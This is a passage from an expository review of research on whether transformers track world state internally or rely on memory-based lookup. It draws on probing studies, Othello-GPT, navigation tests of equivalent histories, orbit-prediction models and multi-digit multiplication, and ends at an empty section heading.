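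If a model kept a running state of the whole scene, some activation vector should encode where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the vector at the last word, "the". Global probes predicted which box held each object, while local probes predicted only whether the object was in the box the question was about. For objects mentioned in the story, the global probes of CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3 accuracy at every layer (chance was about 0.12), and the local probes came close to 0.9 (chance was about 0.5). Probes on Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast. Other probes could identify which objects the story had mentioned, so the vector held some general information, but it wasn't sorted by box.

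Probes for the queried box's earlier contents were less accurate than probes for its final contents and peaked at about the same depth. If the model had worked through the changes to the box one after another, in successive layers at the last word, the earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model instead gathers the relevant pieces from the whole text in parallel once the question arrives, which is a memory-based shortcut in the sense used here.

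Patching individual attention heads showed how this works for an added object. Some heads link the object to its box number where the sentence introduces it. At the end of the story, other heads match the box number in the question to that earlier box number and pass on the object's position. A last group then copies the object from that position. For the early steps, the model uses mostly different heads for objects in the initial description than for objects in later "put" sentences, but both sets of heads transmit the position in the same form.

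The model handles removed objects differently. Tang and colleagues trained probes to classify each pair of box and object as present, removed or never there. The probes could detect "removed" at both the object's name and the box number, and were more accurate at the box number. But erasing this signal at the object's name made the model include the removed object in its answer, while erasing it at the box number did not. The probes had therefore found information at the box number that the model's output didn't depend on.

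A removal tag on the name cannot depend on the box in "Remove the jar from Box 2", because a transformer processes "jar" without access to the words after it. The tag just suppresses the jar everywhere. In the standard test stories this never causes an error, since each object occurs only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause errors in three other situations and wrote 300 stories for each:

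- The story removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it. For example, the hat is in Box 3, and the story says to remove it from Box 0.
- Two boxes contain objects with the same name, and the story removes only one of them.
- The story removes an object and later puts it into another box.

The table gives the share of stories in which the model wrongly left the object out, and the share of these errors that disappeared when the researchers erased the tag at the best single layer.

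| Situation | Errors, CodeLlama-13B | Errors, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same name in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Object put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

This is some of the best evidence that a memory-based method causes a particular failure, because the researchers predicted the errors from the mechanism and could undo many of them by changing it. Erasing the tag shows that a flaw in this lookup method causes the errors, but it does not give the model a running state. A lookup that tied each removal to its box would avoid the first two kinds of error. An object that returns is harder to track, because the model must also account for the order of events. Llama-3.1-70B almost always got these cases right, which the global tag alone cannot explain. Its 50% repair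 rate on them is based on about three stories.

The absence of a global state is less certain than the presence of the tag. The probes used prompts without instructions or solved examples. In this format, CodeLlama-13B listed exactly the right objects in only 2 to 29% of cases, excluding empty boxes, depending on how many changes had affected the queried box. Llama-3.1-70B got 26 to 56% right in the same format, but 57 to 91% with two solved examples in the prompt. A model that mostly fails at a task might lack a representation that a more successful model would have. The state could also be spread over many positions, or take a form that a linear probe cannot read.

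### A board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves in the board game Othello. Its input was only a list of the squares played, such as C5 and D6, without the board or the rules. In Othello, a move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the whole history of the game. The model's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers excluded all games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on normal games was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorized games.

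They then used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that the probe itself might be computing the board. The comparison partly answers this, because the untrained network's activations also carry information about the moves, but the same type of probe could not reconstruct the board from them.

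*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe can read the board if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Earlier linear probes missed this because they classified discs as black or white. Whether "mine" means black or white depends on whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot reverse its meaning from one move to the next. The state in the box stories could also be linearly readable in a coding that the global probes did not use.

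The model also uses this board to predict moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output for one disc switched colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both missing and wrongly included moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. In positions that no legal game could reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A lookup of familiar positions could not produce correct predictions for unreachable ones, so the predictions must depend on a board representation that works outside the training distribution.

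*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a model that updates an internal state. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the model first updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. The experiments provide much stronger evidence that the model uses this board than that it updates it.

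*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the forum LessWrong, found that the model computes the board state using many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is that if a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the discs on B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. The model's estimate for a single square often rises and falls from layer to layer, as one would expect if many fallible rules contribute to it.

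The second half of the computation looked similar. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and single neurons in three of the middle layers identified about 75% of them almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game. The report's evidence does not rule out that the model also contains one concise algorithm. A commenter pointed out that a compact algorithm can look like a mass of unrelated local checks when all its steps run in parallel, as in a fast circuit for addition. A long list of rules is therefore weak evidence against an underlying algorithm unless someone also shows that the list has no short description.

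Another comment on the report gives a stronger reason to doubt that the model updates the board move by move. If the board is complete only in a middle layer, the lower layers cannot use it at the next move, a limit that Mozer and colleagues described. A game can last 60 moves, but the model has only eight layers. An associative scan would help little, because the discs that a move flips depend on the board at the time. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) reports an average of 2.2 flipped discs per move. A table of every move's effect on every possible board would be far too large for any network, so a set of approximate rules may be close to the best that a transformer of this size can do.

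Three further results point the same way:

- *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could read the board even in a one-layer Othello-GPT, which has no room for a chain of updates.
- When Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited a disc in one middle layer, the next layer could change it back. They had to repeat the edit in every later layer to make it last. The model was evidently still drawing on the original moves, and not just on the board it had already formed.
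- Moderately powerful probes read a disc best when its colour had last changed some time ago, but not too long ago. They did worse just after a change and again much later. A reliable running state would be correct right after each update and stay correct until the next.

### Belief states built by addition

Moves determine a board position exactly, but in many processes the observed symbols give only a probability for each hidden state. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* tested small transformers on two such processes. One of them, Mess3, has three hidden states, each of which tends to persist and to emit its own symbol. The correct probabilities over these states, called beliefs, form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64 activation values reproduced this fractal. When the researchers randomly reassigned the beliefs to different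 inputs, the map no longer recovered any structure, so the pattern was not an artefact of fitting.

The other process, RRXOR, repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who doesn't know where the groups of three begin can be in 36 different belief states. Many of these give the same prediction for the next bit and differ only in their predictions for later bits. The trained transformer kept such states apart, though the incentive argument suggests that it might not. The distances between its internal representations closely followed the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) and only loosely followed the distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31).

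This was true only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers. No single layer contained the full belief state, and the final layer represented it poorly. This is consistent with the earlier example of A and B, where the final-layer vector did not need to hold information irrelevant to the next token. The RRXOR network keeps the distinctions across its layers, so its final layer does not provide a single vector that an update rule could take as input.

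The exact update for such a process is recursive. If η is the current list of probabilities and T^(x) contains the probabilities of emitting symbol x while moving between each pair of hidden states, the new belief is

η' = η T^(x) / (sum of the entries of η T^(x))

The paper leaves open whether the network performs this calculation. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 does something else. Its attention layer starts from the average probabilities and adds a separate correction for each past symbol:

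P(S_t) + Σ_s [P(S_t | z_s) − P(S_t)]

Here S_t is the hidden state at position t and z_s is the symbol at position s. Each correction depends on only one symbol, so the layer can compute all the corrections at once. The feed-forward network then adjusts the total towards the exact belief.

In one of the versions they trained on, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. The symbol matches the new state with probability 0.6. The effect of a symbol then shrinks by a factor of 0.55 with each later step. If the network reads nothing but zeros, the probability of the state that favours zero develops as follows:

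| Zeros read | Exact belief | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| 4 | 0.808 | 0.872 |

The sum drifts too high because it adds each zero as new evidence, even though the earlier zeros had already made the next one more likely. The feed-forward network has to remove this excess, which it can do separately at each position.

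The attention weights in the trained network fell with distance at the predicted rate. The theory also predicted that if the hidden state changes often enough, a symbol's effect alternates between positive and negative at successive distances. A single attention head cannot reproduce this pattern because its weights are never negative. One-head networks did perform worse on such data, and two-head networks reached the predicted solution.

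A linear probe on the final layer of this network would find a nearly perfect belief state, but the network never uses one belief to compute the next. This shortcut should still work fairly well on longer inputs, because a symbol ten places back has about a four-hundredth of its original effect and more distant symbols add little. The same formula cannot work for RRXOR, where no earlier bit is informative by itself and the network has to combine two of them.

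Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, added a causal test. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three tokens in random order. One token stands for a cause, which is plus or minus with equal probability. The other two stand for effects, each of which matches the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. When the match probability is 0.8, one plus effect makes a plus cause four times as likely as a minus cause, and two plus effects make it sixteen times as likely. One plus effect and one minus effect leave both causes equally likely.

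These networks also combine evidence in parallel. One attention layer takes roughly the average of the tokens read so far, with weights that depend only on position. Two matching effects have the same average as one, so the average captures the direction of the evidence but not its amount. The final normalization step supplies the amount. When there are two tokens, the parts of the vector that identify them partly cancel, which makes the vector shorter. Normalization then scales the vector up more, which strengthens the belief.

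To test whether the networks use this belief, Mohammadpour and Franke pushed the activations along the belief direction and checked the predictions for both the cause and the other effect. After one plus effect in the 0.8 context, for example, the cause should be plus with probability 0.8 and the other effect with probability 0.68. As they varied the push, the two predictions changed together almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. For one context in each network, they had left out all training on predicting the cause from two effects. The mechanism carried over to that context, but it gave two matching effects too little weight. This is good evidence that a transformer can use a belief state and partly transfer it to new cases, but we can infer little about long sequences because the networks had at most two effects to combine.

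### From a decodable state to an updated one

Probes can show that a state is readable from a network's activations, and the Othello edits show that the output depends on that state. Neither shows that the network carries the state forward. The Othello edits changed activations only at the latest move and measured only the prediction that followed. To demonstrate updating, researchers would have to edit the model's representation of the board after move 20, leave later positions alone, and find the edited disc in its representation after move 21. In a transformer, such an edit can reach the next position only through higher layers, and the model can also rebuild the original disc from the list of moves. Behavioural tests address the problem without examining activations, by checking whether a model treats equivalent histories alike.

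None of the networks described here clearly passes the test for updating, so the disagreement is mainly about whether they form a state at all. Much of that disagreement may come from differences in what the tasks require. Othello-GPT needs the board to predict every move, and the permutation models received the correct arrangement as a label at every step. A general language model reading a story about boxes rarely has to predict anything that depends on the contents of all seven. Even the question concerns only one box, and the model doesn't learn which one until the end. As the incentive argument would suggest, a state appears in models whose training continually requires it.

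Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording also matters. In their stories, the answer always appears in the text and every change names the object it affects, so a model can often answer by finding the right name and copying it. In the permutation task, the symbol for the final arrangement appears in the input only by chance, and the model has to compose the permutations to identify it. Explicit names may therefore favour lookup even in a model that could compose changes when necessary.

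These explanations are plausible but untested, because the studies differ in model size, training and task all at once. For a cleaner comparison, researchers could use the box stories to fine-tune one model on questions about a single box at the end and another on questions about all the boxes after every sentence, then run the same probes on both. They could also replace some of the object names with descriptions such as "the object that was in Box 2", so that the model would have to work out what the box contained before it had a name to copy.

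## Testing whether models treat equivalent histories alike

A compact state drops the differences between histories that lead to the same situation. If a model predicts from such a state, it should make the same predictions after any of those histories.

### When two histories are equivalent

Suppose one driver goes a block north and then a block east, and another goes a block east and then a block north. On a regular street grid, both reach the same corner, so any list of turns that is legal for one from there is legal for the other. Now suppose the drivers are at different corners on the same street, one three blocks west of a river and the other two blocks west. Both can drive one or two blocks east, but only the first can drive three.

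By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about finite automata, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. If they lead to different states, some continuation is legal after one but not the other, though the shortest such continuation may be several steps long.

Checking only whether a model's next step is legal can therefore be very misleading. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

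They propose two kinds of score instead. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above some threshold, usually 0.01. Sequence compression uses pairs of histories that end in the same state, and the score is the share of pairs after which the model accepts the same continuations. Sequence distinction uses pairs that end in different states, q1 and q2. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from q1 but not from q2, and M the set of continuations that the model accepts after the first history but not after the second. Then

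distinction recall = |B ∩ M| / |B|

Distinction precision is the share of the model's own shortest distinguishing continuations that really are legal from q1 and illegal from q2.

A model needs both compression and distinction, since one that gave the same predictions after every history would have perfect compression and no distinction. Distinction is hard when different states look the same. For example, if two computer users copy different texts and then open the same blank editor, their screens match until they paste. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) builds test cases of this kind for models that predict screens.

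Detour robustness measures the practical consequences. The researchers replace some of the model's turns with other legal ones as it generates a route, then count how many routes still reach the destination legally.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues matched the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, then computed routes between these points. One training set contained 2.9 million shortest paths, and another contained 31 million shortest paths with random delays added to the streets. A third contained 91 million random walks unrelated to the rides. Each example listed the origin, the destination and a series of compass directions. The transformers, with 89 million or 1.5 billion parameters, never received the map. The state in this task is the current intersection and the destination.

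By the usual measures the models did very well. The one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the last layer in 91 to 99% of cases, depending on the training set. The new scores were much lower:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
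|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model separated different states almost perfectly, but it failed half of the tests in which two histories led to the same state. A probe can therefore recover the correct intersection from a model whose predictions also depend on the route taken to reach it.

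Detours had very different effects on the three models. This is the share of routes that stayed valid:

| Turns replaced at random | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The held-out shortest paths average about 39 turns, so with a 1% detour rate, about 32% of them would include at least one detour. The failure rate was 31%, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. After a detour, a network that reduced its history to the current intersection and the destination would still be in a familiar situation, while one that relied on the whole list of turns would have a list unlike any in its training data.

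Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. For the random-walk model, the map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need bridges to cross others. As a control, they changed directions at random in correct routes until the share of invalid routes matched the model's. The map drawn from these was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just occasional slips. But the control's errors are easy to repair. After a single changed label, the rest of the route still continues from the correct next corner, so the algorithm can usually fix it with a short false street.

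### How strict the compression test is

To pass a compression test, a model's predictions after two equivalent histories have to agree on every turn of up to 30 sampled continuations. If there were 30 continuations of 25 turns each, a model whose predictions disagreed independently on one turn in a thousand would pass only 47% of the tests. The random-walk model's score of 0.50 is therefore compatible with nearly identical predictions after equivalent histories. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, this model scored 100%.

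The threshold also matters a great deal. These are the random-walk model's scores in a smaller run at different thresholds:

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every threshold, which is true in the sense that none gets a perfect score. But at a threshold of 0.0001, this model is far closer to coherent than you would think from the headline figure.

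The two models trained on shortest paths have low distinction scores partly because the test counts every existing street as a legal turn. Even a perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, so many of the continuations that distinguish one state from another would fall below the test's probability threshold. The detour test uses no threshold, so this doesn't explain the models' failures there.

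Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, avoid the threshold by comparing internal vectors. They trained small transformers to navigate graphs with 100 nodes, and the models reached about 97% accuracy. On street-like graphs, final-layer vectors for routes with the same goal and next position had an average cosine similarity of only 0.22, compared with 0.03 for unrelated pairs and 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. Training the models to predict four tokens ahead raised the similarity to 0.32. Low similarity is weaker evidence than different predictions that a model treats equivalent histories differently, because two vectors can differ in many directions that don't affect the output.

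Depth may also be part of the explanation. The shortest-path model had only 12 layers. Teoh and colleagues, who used the taxi data to test next-latent prediction, trained transformers with 48 narrow layers and found that adding layers helped substantially, while widening them hardly helped. Depth can't be the whole explanation, since the random-walk model also had 48 layers.

Language models have also done poorly on this test. GPT-4, now long superseded, solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people. But when Vafa and colleagues gave it two sets of clues that allowed the same seatings, it judged further clues the same way under both sets in only 21% of cases.

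### Games, random play and the variety of training data

The same architecture can nearly pass the whole test. Vafa and colleagues applied it to two of the Othello models that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained, one on about 132,000 championship games and the other on 20 million random ones. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression, while the random-game model scored 0.98 and was almost perfect on distinction. When half of each model's moves were replaced by random legal ones, the random-game model completed 99% of games without an illegal move, compared with 1% for the championship model. A transformer can therefore learn to treat equivalent histories alike from next-token prediction alone. We can't tell from this comparison whether the amount of data or its variety made the difference, because the random set was both larger and more varied.

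Passing doesn't show that a model updates a state, since Othello-GPT seems to rebuild the board from the list of moves.

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) takes a more favourable view of what appears to be the same championship model. The researchers gave the model 1,000 sequences of random legal moves, very unlike the games in its training data. Its top choice for the next move was legal 95% of the time on average, and 88% after 15 moves.

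These results are compatible with the compression score of zero. If a model makes a legal move 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes about 5% of 60-move games without an error. Vafa and colleagues measured the same figure, 0.05, when they replaced one move in ten. The two studies describe similar behaviour but differ in whether they measure single moves or consistency over whole games.

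Rohekar and colleagues also tried to explain when the model succeeds. They treated the last layer's attention weights as measures of how strongly each move influenced later ones, and used statistical independence tests to infer which moves had made others possible. For example, one move may flip a disc that allows a capture two moves later. The model's next move was legal more often when this causal structure was clearer. This result is a correlation, and it depends on the assumption that attention weights reflect causal influence. Even if the account is right, the structure is a graph of past moves that grows with the game, so it would be an organized use of memory rather than a compact state.

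In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) found that training on random games does not always help in chess. They object to the probability threshold and test only whether an opponent that plays legal moves can get the model to make an illegal one. An opponent that moved at random succeeded in 95% of games against a model trained on 500,000 random games, 67% against one trained on 10 million, and 11% against one trained on 16 million human games. Another opponent chose each move to maximize the probability that the model assigned to an illegal reply. It drew an illegal move from the model trained on 10 million random games 97% of the time, and none of the 24 models in the study always played legally. Scarce data thus explains part of the failure, but models trained on more data still made errors that an opponent could find. In most of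 these models, unlike in Othello-GPT, the board that a linear probe could read had no causal role in the next move.

### Adapting a model to new questions about the same state

A model might keep a good state but use it only for the predictions it was trained to make. Vafa, Chang and colleagues test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) with an inductive-bias probe, which examines how a model generalizes from a little new data. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 examples, and repeat this with 100 different labellings. If the model generalizes based on state, its predictions for two histories that reach the same state should agree in every repetition, and its predictions for different states should often differ. They score the model on each of these two properties, rescaling the scores so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect.

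They compared five architectures on a line of five cells and on Othello. For Othello they also fine-tuned the models to report whether the board held more black or more white discs:

| Model | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states | Majority colour, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79% |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 90% |
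| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97% |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |

The transformer did worst on the line task, as the hypothesis predicts. On Othello, it scored highest for treating identical boards alike, and it learned to predict the majority colour better than three of the four recurrent models. A model can evidently score poorly on this probe and still adapt well to a real question about the board.

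When the models confused different Othello boards, the boards often had the same legal next moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves matched and 0.63 when they differed. This fits the incentive argument. But the simple RNN showed a larger gap, with scores of 0.52 and 0.80. Since the RNN has no access to past tokens, next-token training explains this pattern better than such access does.

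### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

The same study asks whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has learned the physics behind them. Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions of planets' positions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the force between two bodies follows from it:

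F ∝ m1 · m2 / r²

They fine-tuned the model to predict this force and then ran symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m1)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple nearest-neighbour method given the true state led to Newton's law every time. Training on pairs of bodies with similar masses did not help.

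The formulas show that the model predicted forces badly, but not that it applied five strange laws of its own, because a search for a formula will return something for any set of poor predictions.

In their reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) first blame the way the coordinates entered the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear map from the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and circular orbits came out as blurred clouds. A model that can't measure distance accurately can't compute a force that depends on the square of the distance. This is a fault in the input format, and it would also affect a model with a running state.

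They then used continuous coordinates, added noise in training so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the model could attend to. Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

where a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. When the model could attend to only two positions, a linear probe read the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions this fell to about 0.9, but the probe could then read the dimensions of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998. The longer window had led the model to fit Kepler's ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve.

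Restricting the transformer's memory therefore led it to learn a different solution, a local update rule. But the version with the long window predicted distant positions more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. That version may also have a compact state, since the ellipse, the direction of travel and the current position determine the whole future of one planet around a fixed sun. The two solutions should make different predictions when something disturbs the orbit, such as another planet. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that only the local, Newtonian solution would then generalize.

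### Mazes and the form of memory

In *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (September 2026), Potapov trains small transformers from scratch to predict where an agent ends up in a maze. The model receives the maze as rows of text characters, and the test mazes never appear in training. In the easiest task, the text shows the agent's current position and the model predicts the result of one move. With about 2,200 examples, accuracy was 100% on 3×3 mazes, 98.9% on 4×4 mazes and 82.5% on 4×5 mazes. Reaching 100% on the largest mazes took 6,758 examples, although the rules of movement were the same. In 3×4 mazes with rivers that carry the agent along, accuracy was only 95.6% after more than 10,000 examples, some of them from other types of maze.

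The input shows where the agent starts and there is only one move, so failure to keep a running state can't explain these errors. They more likely come from difficulty reading a two-dimensional layout from a line of characters. For instance, the cell above the agent is a full row back in the text, and that distance changes with the width of the maze.

Harder tasks show only the starting map and a series of moves, so the model has to work out the intermediate positions. Potapov compared the plain transformer with two kinds of added memory. One was a set of extra vectors with no particular structure. The other was a grid of vectors that started from the map's layout and changed after each move, without any labels for the intermediate positions. The grid came in two versions. In one, the part of the network that wrote the answer could still consult the original text, and in the other it could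 use only the final grid. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Task | Plain | Unstructured memory | Grid, with text | Grid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 maze, four moves | 97.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 | 100 |
| 4×4 maze, two moves | 95.1 | 88.6 | 97.6 | 100 |
| 3×4 maze with rivers, two moves | 88.1 | 86.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |

The unstructured memory gave the model more capacity, and the model fitted the training data perfectly on the 3×3 task, but the memory didn't help on new mazes. The grid has a layout that matches the maze and is updated after every move, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. Potapov also didn't match the models for size.

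The two grid versions are a closer comparison, though their output stages also differ. Both carry a state forward from move to move, but accuracy improved little or not at all in the version that could still use the original text when answering. In the version that could not, accuracy rose on all three tasks. We would expect this if access to the text had kept the model from relying on its state.

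## Failures on multi-step composition tasks

Long multiplication uses only one-digit products and additions, but it has to keep several intermediate results and combine them at the right point. A model can get every kind of step right in isolation and still fail at the whole. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied such failures in GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all long superseded, on three tasks:

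- multiplying two numbers of up to five digits
- logic puzzles in which clues determine the owner, pet and other attributes of each house
- choosing numbers from a list so that no two are neighbours and their sum is as large as possible (from 3, 2, 1, 5, the best choice is 3 and 5)

### Multiplication as a graph

Dziri and colleagues describe each problem as a computation graph. The nodes are the values that arise in the calculation, and arrows lead to each value from the values that produce it. A slightly simplified graph for 23 × 47 looks like this:

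| Layer | Operation | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the digits | 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| 1 | Multiply single digits | 3×7 = 21, 2×7 = 14, 3×4 = 12, 2×4 = 8 |
| 2 | Split into last digit and carry | 21 gives 1, carry 2; 12 gives 2, carry 1 |
| 3 | Add the carries | 14 + 2 = 16, 8 + 1 = 9 |
| 4 | Join the digits | 161, 92 |
| 5 | Shift and add | 161 + 920 = 1081 |

The reasoning depth is 5, the number of steps on the longest path from a digit to the answer. Dividing the 17 nodes by this depth gives an average parallelism of 3.4, a rough measure of how many values the calculation handles at once.

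With no examples in the prompt, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy on all three tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew, and it was lower for graphs with more parallelism.

To test whether the models just lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, the largest of which were three digits by three or four digits by two. The model was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but did badly on larger ones. Training on written-out steps led to the same pattern. Some models start to generalize long after they have fitted their training data, an effect known as grokking, so the researchers also continued training for 60 epochs at a cost of $50,000. Accuracy on larger problems did not improve.

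Their explanation is that the models match fragments of the graph, each made up of one node and everything that leads to it. The fragment for 161 consists of the digits 2, 3 and 7, their products and the carry, and it also occurs in 23 × 57. The fragment for 92 also occurs in 23 × 41. Training on these two problems therefore covers every part of 23 × 47 except the final addition. In the multiplication and list tasks, the fragments of correctly solved test problems had appeared in the training data much more often than those of failed problems.

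We would expect this correlation if the models were matching, but it doesn't establish that they were. Fragments that are common in training may also belong to easier problems, and the researchers couldn't check how the models reached their answers because they had no access to the activations.

An error in the written steps is local if a step goes wrong on correct inputs, as in 3 × 7 = 24. It is a propagation error if the step is right but its inputs are wrong. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, so the models were better at single steps than at whole chains. Dziri and colleagues also argue that small errors compound over many steps, which would happen with or without a compact state. For four-digit by two-digit problems, a size the paper describes as unseen in training for this analysis, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one faulty step, so the answer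 evidently did not always depend on the steps before it.

The list task is the closest of the three to state tracking. To find the largest possible sum, a model only has to track the best sum so far and the best sum that leaves out the latest number. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, these pairs are (3, 0), (3, 3), (4, 3) and (8, 4). It can then go back through the list to find which numbers to choose. But the GPT-3 model trained on written steps also failed on longer lists, even though it could write its intermediate results into the text, so a missing internal state can't fully explain that failure.

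### How later models do

Models have since become much better at multiplication. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that GPT-4o starts to struggle at four digits and o1, an early reasoning model, beyond nine. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), by the GitHub user sanand0, tests models on seven fixed multiplications, five times each. By the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 had each got all 35 right, including a product of two nine-digit numbers.

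No model had solved that last problem in May 2025, but a rounding error had made the answer key wrong at the time, so the progress may be smaller than it looks. The product of the two numbers, 987,654,321 and 123,456,789, could also have appeared in a model's training data.

A broader test in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) still found a limit on multiplication. Frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, smaller models collapsed at four, and every model failed at 15. The models could manage addition of equally long numbers, so length alone wasn't the problem. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* predicts accuracy from the total number of digits multiplied by the number of nonzero digits, a proxy for the number of operations. Accuracy often approached zero once this product passed 100, and the measure predicted accuracy for text, images and audio. *ZebraLogic* (2025) found a similar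 decline as puzzles got larger, even for o1.

When small models answer immediately, their errors can look like partial calculations. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 multiplications to five open models, which got between 25% and 61% right. Accuracy fell as the number of carries rose, but the wrong answers of one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1% on average. When the tens digit of its answer was wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. The model had apparently computed the digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. Llama and Gemma models did not show this pattern, so it does not describe how transformers fail in general.

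These failures do not reflect a general inability to chain steps. Bolton and colleagues note that language models have recently produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which takes far more steps than any puzzle in *Faith and Fate*. Models still struggle to do many exact steps without writing them down, and to explain why, we need to look inside a model.

### Why standard training fails at four digits

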